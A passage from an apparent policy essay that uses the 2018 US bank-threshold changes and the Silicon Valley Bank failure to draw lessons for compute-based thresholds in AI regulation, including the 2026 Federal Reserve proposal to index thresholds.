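The higher threshold had drawbacks as well as benefits. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) uses data from 2015 to early 2020 to compare two groups of banks. The 2018 law gave those with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets relief from the stricter rules, while those with $10 billion to $50 billion had never been subject to them. After the law passed, the larger banks became more profitable and spent less on compliance, but they also took more risk than the smaller ones, and the risk they posed to the financial system rose.

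The study measures a bank's risk mainly by the change in its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Some of the increase could be useful lending that Congress had wanted to encourage. The comparison group is also imperfect, because a bank with $45 billion in assets became free to grow past $50 billion and may have changed its behaviour too. Even so, the result suggests that raising an outdated threshold can do more than remove paperwork.

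Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is the best-known test of the change. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve found that without the 2018 law and the regulations that followed it, supervisors would have started yearly stress tests of the bank in 2020. Under the new rules, the first test was due in 2024, the year after the bank failed.

The old rules would also have required the bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In February 2023 it held only 83 per cent of the required amount, about $14 billion too little. The bank was below the asset threshold for this requirement, but it would have been covered under a second criterion because it had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure.

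Weighting the assets differently might not have revealed the danger. The bank's main capital ratio, which uses risk-weighted assets, was a comfortable 12.1 per cent at the end of 2022. Those weights mostly reflect the chance that borrowers will not repay, but the bank's bonds had lost value because interest rates had risen. Counting the losses on bonds it was free to sell would have lowered the ratio to 10.4 per cent. Effective compute could similarly miss a danger that came from one particular skill if its weights were based on general test scores.

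It is still uncertain how much the higher threshold contributed to the failure. The review notes that the bank might have limited its size and foreign exposure to avoid the old rules. According to VOA, the review concluded that tougher requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have saved it. The Federal Reserve also blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, who were slow to make the bank fix the problems they had found.

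A newer independent review puts more emphasis on the supervisors and found deep cultural failures in the Federal Reserve's oversight (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). Its preliminary version reassesses three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, argues instead that decisions by the Federal Reserve's own board made SVB's failure possible.

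Both explanations matter for AI. A well-placed threshold achieves little if the regulator finds a danger and does not act on it. If new duties take years to begin, as the stress tests did, a developer could release several generations of models before they take effect.

EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the Fed was drafting a proposal to index its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. Some of these thresholds have not changed in four decades. According to 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a Reuters report, indexing them to the size of the economy could raise the $700 billion threshold to about $960 billion and the $100 billion threshold to about $150 billion. Only Congress can change some of the requirements,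 including the stress tests that begin at $100 billion.

An update every five years may be often enough for banks, because an increase from $700 billion to $960 billion since 2019 is only about 4.6 per cent a year. The largest AI training runs have grown several-fold a year. The size of the economy is also a better index than the largest training run, because the government publishes it and no single bank can do much to change it.

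Bowman argues for indexing because a bank's assets can grow in dollars while its relative size and risk stay the same. This reasoning applies to AI only if the aim is to cover the leading developers, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen is no safer once larger models exist.
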